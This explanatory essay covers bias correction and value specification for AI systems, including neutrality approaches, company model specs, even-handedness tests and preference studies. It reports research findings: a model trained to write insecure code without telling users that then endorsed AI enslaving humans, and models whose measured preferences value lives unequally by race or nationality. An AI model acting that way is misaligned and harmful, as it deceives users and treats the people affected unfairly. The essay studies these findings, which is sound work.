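Judgments of a model's pictures also depend on who is asked. In *I don't see myself represented here at all* (2024), 133 online workers sorted Stable Diffusion's pictures of "a person" by how well each picture matched their own idea of a person. The pictures they most often put near the top were among the least typical of the model's output. *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (2024) found that people inside and outside a region judged pictures of it differently. Outsiders relied on stereotypes. For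 example, one respondent in Southeast Asia expected European backgrounds to be "classy or elegant".

Alternatively, the people shown in the pictures could set the standard. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) worked with three disability communities in richer and poorer parts of the world. The researchers built a model for each community to predict how its members would rate a picture. These models matched the members' ratings significantly better than widely used measures of image quality did. A developer could use the models to filter out pictures that a community dislikes, although members of each community will disagree among themselves.

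### What a majority can and can't decide

When the stakes are low, majority preference is a good way to choose a default. A model asked for a firefighter has to depict a particular one, and it is reasonable to supply what most users in the user's country would consider appropriate and let the others ask for something else. A survey can also test a company's claim about what its users expect.

Preferences are a poor guide to facts, and pictures also influence the beliefs that a survey would measure. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024), participants who saw six pictures, half of them of women, gave less biased answers afterwards than people who had seen none. A developer who always matched pictures to beliefs would keep confirming people's existing mistakes. But the experiment doesn't justify a company choosing pictures to improve its users'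 attitudes. That is a use of power over what people believe, and Richter and colleagues sensibly ask designers to say when they depart from users' expectations.

A majority also has a weak claim to decide how others may portray a small group. Most people will never be deaf or use a wheelchair, so on Broome's view their preferences about such portrayals should count for less than those of deaf people and wheelchair users. This is a reason to ask the group's members first, but it doesn't let them veto accurate pictures they find unflattering.

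A survey doesn't give anyone the authority to impose a preference in hiring. If 80% of the public wanted employers to favour women, or men, rejected applicants would still be entitled to an explanation and to protection under discrimination law. A legislature could change that law after open debate and within constitutional limits, but a company can't change it by collecting a thousand survey responses.

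## What bias correction implies for specifying an AI system's values

The dispute over pictures of doctors could arise over almost any value, because developers train models to imitate people and then want them to behave better than people in some respects. People who write online seldom admit that they don't know something, so a model that imitates them will guess. A developer who wants it to admit ignorance has to decide when it should, then move its outputs away from the learned pattern. Value specification (deciding and stating which values an AI system should act on) therefore raises the same questions as correcting a bias about race or sex.

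### Five decisions behind one political answer

Suppose that users ask a chatbot whether their country should keep the death penalty. In that country 55% of adults want to keep it, but 70% of the essays on the subject in the training data argue for abolition. The uncorrected chatbot usually argues for abolition too. A developer who wants to specify how it should answer has to settle five things:

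- A standard for a good answer. The chatbot could take sides in proportion to public opinion, give each side equal space, or decline to answer.
- A baseline. The developer could treat the essays, public opinion or current law as the position that needs no defence. If current law allows executions and the developer starts from it, only abolitionists have to give reasons.
- A domain. Whether executions deter murder is partly a question of evidence, and equal space could misrepresent the evidence. A user who asks for a speech in favour of abolition wants only one side.
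- An authority. The developer could decide, or leave the decision to the newspaper that puts the chatbot on its website, the user or a legislature.
- A way to revise the rule. The country may abolish the death penalty, or tests may show that the chatbot writes better speeches for one side.

Neither the uncorrected answer nor one that matches public opinion is neutral. Matching public opinion also has a drawback for users. If 55 of every 100 users received an argument for the death penalty and 45 received an argument against it, the answers as a whole would match the public, but each user would see only one side. A written answer can include both sides, but developers don't have that option for a picture of a single doctor.

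### Approximating neutrality

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no answer to a political question can be fully neutral, because a moderate view is also a political position and staying silent helps whichever side is already stronger. Even a commitment to neutrality favours some values, such as tolerance. Nobody can fully verify neutrality either, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hard to know. The paper adds that a model balanced on average may still give a slanted answer to a particular user.

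These arguments show only that no answer can be free of all values, which is a weaker claim than the title suggests. A referee who values fair play can still treat two teams alike. Fisher and colleagues accept something close to this, since they borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality comes in degrees and propose eight ways to approximate it. The table applies these methods to the death penalty.

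| Approximation | What happens when users ask about the death penalty | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The chatbot declines to answer | Users learn nothing |
| Avoidance | It describes current law | It may seem to endorse current law |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents the reasonable views | Someone has to decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | It takes a side and labels the answer as one-sided | The answer may still sway users |
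| Uniform neutrality | It answers everyone alike, whatever their politics or location | It can't adapt to the user |
| Reflective neutrality | It matches each user's own leaning | It reinforces what users already think |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the chatbot's general leanings | The leanings remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Different companies' chatbots lean different ways | Users may never compare them |

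Some kinds of neutrality conflict with each other. For example, a chatbot can't give everyone the same answer and also match each user's politics. A developer that promises "neutrality" therefore hasn't specified much until it says which kind it means.

Fisher and colleagues also tested models from 2024 and early 2025 against the approximation they thought best for each type of question. On political opinions, they wanted a model to give several viewpoints or label its bias. GPT-4o gave several viewpoints 99.3% of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without labelling its bias in about 21% of its answers. On universal human rights, they wanted a direct answer, and they faulted Claude 3.5 Sonnet for presenting several viewpoints 68.8% of the time. But the United Nations declaration they used includes the right to life, which abolitionists cite against the death penalty. Classifying a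 question like this under "rights" rather than "political opinion" therefore settles much of how a model should answer it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic write down

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains that models increasingly need judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

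The Spec is clearest about authority. Newsroom America (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, reports that OpenAI writes the document and sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. A chain of command settles conflicts between their instructions. OpenAI described an earlier version as encouraging thoughtful answers to politically or culturally sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the old and new texts philosophically and practically similar. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

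Faithfulness to intent works well when a user wants a speech against the death penalty, but it helps less when a user asks for a picture of a doctor and has no intention about the doctor's sex. Under a new subsection on context, the model should draw on conversations and memories to work out what the user wants. For example, a user's mention of working in a Danish hospital suggests which country's doctors to draw. But a chatbot that remembers a user's conservative opinions could also use them to decide how to present the death penalty, which would turn faithfulness into reflective neutrality. A rule about context therefore also needs to specify the domain it applies to.

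*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a document Anthropic uses to train Claude, describes the values and behaviour that the company intends Claude to have. On contested political questions, Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information and not to volunteer opinions. Fortune (2025) reports similar rules in Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. Under these rules, Claude should use neutral terminology and be able to pass an "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing a view so well that its holders would accept the description.

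A neutral term may not exist, however. "Undocumented immigrant" and "illegal alien" can refer to the same person, and many readers take either phrase as a sign of the speaker's politics.

Both companies can revise their documents whenever they like. The constitution published in January 2026 does not specify who must approve a change, so it is weakest on the last of the five decisions.

### Measuring even-handedness

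Anthropic published a test of political even-handedness in November 2025. The test gives a model two requests on one topic from opposite political sides, such as to defend a Democratic health policy and a Republican one. Another model grades whether it engages with both requests equally well. According to Fortune, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. The companies have since replaced these models.

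Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the main grader, which is awkward in a test that also scored Claude. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check that used GPT-5 as the grader on 250 prompts. The two graders' scores differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Both graders were measuring "even-handedness", but GPT-5 applied a standard closer to tone and Claude applied one closer to substance.

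OpenAI published a different kind of test in October 2025. It used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grading model checked each answer for five faults, such as presenting a political opinion as the chatbot's own or covering only one side. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed any sign of political bias. That rate is low partly because most conversations with ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics.

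Anthropic's test compares a model's answer with its answer to the opposite request, while OpenAI's compares each answer with a written ideal of objectivity. A chatbot that wrote equally good essays for both parties but kept adding its own opinions could pass the first test and fail the second. Equal treatment also gives poor results when the facts favour one side, as when a chatbot writes equally persuasive essays for and against the claim that vaccines cause autism. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) calls for political answers that are comprehensive, accurate and balanced, but a developer still has to decide which comes first when they conflict.

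The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* argues that the company was aligning Claude with current political demands in the United States. It notes that Claude's answers can include lines about respecting "the importance of traditional values and institutions". The timing fits, since the government had a few months earlier ordered agencies not to buy "woke" models. But a political motive would not make the standard wrong. Whether such a line is slanted depends on whether Claude acknowledges progressive values just as readily, which paired requests can test.

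### Does a correction spread?

Training a model to stop marking down women's résumés may also change how it behaves on other tasks, because narrow training can have broad effects. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o, after being trained to write insecure code without telling the user, also gave hostile answers to unrelated questions, including that AI should enslave humans. This didn't happen when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class. The model seems to have learned from the code's implied purpose as well as from the code itself. The experiment didn't involve correcting a bias, but its result is a reason to check a corrected model on tasks the correction wasn't meant to affect.

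The best-known evidence of unintended values comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, swapped the order of the options, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, chosen to fit the answers. In their formula, the probability that a model prefers x to y is

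P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which equals one half when the averages are equal and approaches 1 as x's average rises further above the other. The formula fitted larger models' choices better, so those choices were more consistent.

To compare groups, the researchers varied the number of people saved, N, and fitted a curve for each group:

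U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

They concluded that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. If a is the same for both countries, then b is higher for Japan by a × ln(10), or about 2.3a. Because the curve is logarithmic, the ratio is very sensitive to this difference. Halving the difference would reduce the ratio from 10 to about 3.

Small changes in the question change the ratios a great deal. The original wording leaves out what happens to the people in the option that the model rejects. In a rerun that specified they would die, GPT-4o's ratio fell from about 6 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a scale with a "no preference" option. The model chose that option every time, but on a scale without it, the model again preferred some countries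 to others.

Wording also affects how models answer questions that aren't about lives. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent versions of a voting problem. The models chose the second option 4.3% of the time in one version and 68.8% in the other.

Khan and colleagues are right that a forced choice can make a faint tendency look like a firm value. But the "no preference" answers don't prove that the model is impartial, because it may have learned that they are acceptable. A hospital with one free bed also can't choose "no preference". Neither experiment tested whether the tendency remains when the model is also told how ill each patient is, which is what the hospital needs to know.

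In October 2025, the pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium repeated the test on newer models in *LLM Exchange Rates Updated*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued saving a white person from terminal illness one eighth as much as saving a Black person, and GPT-5 valued white people one twentieth as much as other groups. Every model tested except Grok 4 Fast showed a large gap by race or sex. The results depended heavily on the measure. When the question concerned years of healthy life, Gemini 2.5 Flash valued white people about half as much as others, a much smaller gap than for terminal illness. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" first among immigration categories and "illegal aliens" second from the bottom, so it was reacting at least partly to the words. Letting the models reason before answering brings the ratios much closer to equality, but Arctotherium couldn't afford to do so.

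Research from 2026 confirms that models have consistent preferences but gives less reason to think that these act as goals. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) used the same method on seven newer models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94% of the choices that the researchers had held back. The models then wrote essays, grant proposals and other texts for an imaginary competition, and were told that the sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their text won. Judges who didn't know the outcome preferred the text written for the model's favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could write better, because judges preferred their texts 76.8% of the time when the researchers urged them to try hard. This is good evidence against the fear that a model secretly works to advance one nationality, but it doesn't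 show that a model would treat people fairly when asked to choose between them.

Where researchers have tested such choices directly, the gaps are mostly much smaller than Arctotherium's ratios. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) measures how much more often models decide for a group than against it in moral dilemmas. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference was +2.2 points for white people, +1.4 for Black people and −4.1 for Hispanic people. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a larger gap of −15.8 points for Hispanic people. In *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?* (2026), seven models favoured women, but only 51.8% to 54.6% of the time.

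None of this shows that bias corrections caused the preferences. Mazeika and colleagues suspect the preferences come from training data, because larger models from different companies have similar ones. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) found that several models disadvantage men in moral dilemmas, and notes that this is consistent with a human tendency. An uncorrected model could have learned this tendency from human writing.

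The evidence that post-training plays a part is stronger for some other groups. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), human participants rated transgender job applicants significantly worse than other men. So did some base models, which have had no post-training. Most of the models, especially the post-trained ones, rated transgender applicants more favourably. Post-training may therefore have reversed a learned pattern instead of removing it, but it involves much more than bias correction, so the comparison can't identify the cause. A developer would have to train two copies of a model that differ only in one correction, then compare them on unrelated questions to find out.

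Mazeika and colleagues show that a deliberate change in values can carry over to new questions. They had a language model simulate an assembly of citizens with profiles drawn from US census data, then trained a small Llama model to match the assembly's preferences. The Llama model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its political bias visibly fell. This carryover is useful because nobody can write a training example for every situation, but a mistaken correction could spread in the same way.

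### Thin rules or stated values

These difficulties can seem to support opposite conclusions. One is that developers should specify as little as possible and let procedures and users decide the rest. OpenAI makes this case when it explains why it doesn't want its models to independently pursue the company's goal of benefiting humanity. If models used OpenAI's view of what is good for society to decide which instructions to obey, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Specifying less also limits the damage from a mistaken value, because a user who dislikes the default can ask for something else.

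But a chain of command can rank only the instructions people give. When nobody has given any, as with the doctor's sex, a learned pattern determines the output. The ranking is also a moral choice, because it leaves out people who can't give instructions, such as the applicants a hiring model screens. OpenAI supplements instructions with substantive commitments, including its boundaries and its value of care, which covers the people the model's work affects.

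The other lesson is that developers can't avoid such commitments and should state them openly. Arctotherium urges companies to decide what their models should value, publish it and test whether the models comply. Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" that would show a model's leanings on economic and social questions separately, with different labels for different countries. Publishing values, like disclosing corrections, makes them easier to criticise but doesn't settle who may set them.

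The case for stating values is strongest where a model affects people who didn't choose to use it. A developer should say that a person's race or nationality doesn't change the value of their life, and should test whether the model's outputs are consistent with this in the kinds of decisions its customers make. Few people would accept leaving that to each user. The death penalty is different, because users can reasonably disagree about it and are entitled to make up their own minds. A minimal rule, such as presenting the main arguments and helping users write for either side, is better there than a company position. That rule is based on respect for users' judgment, which is itself a value the developer should state.
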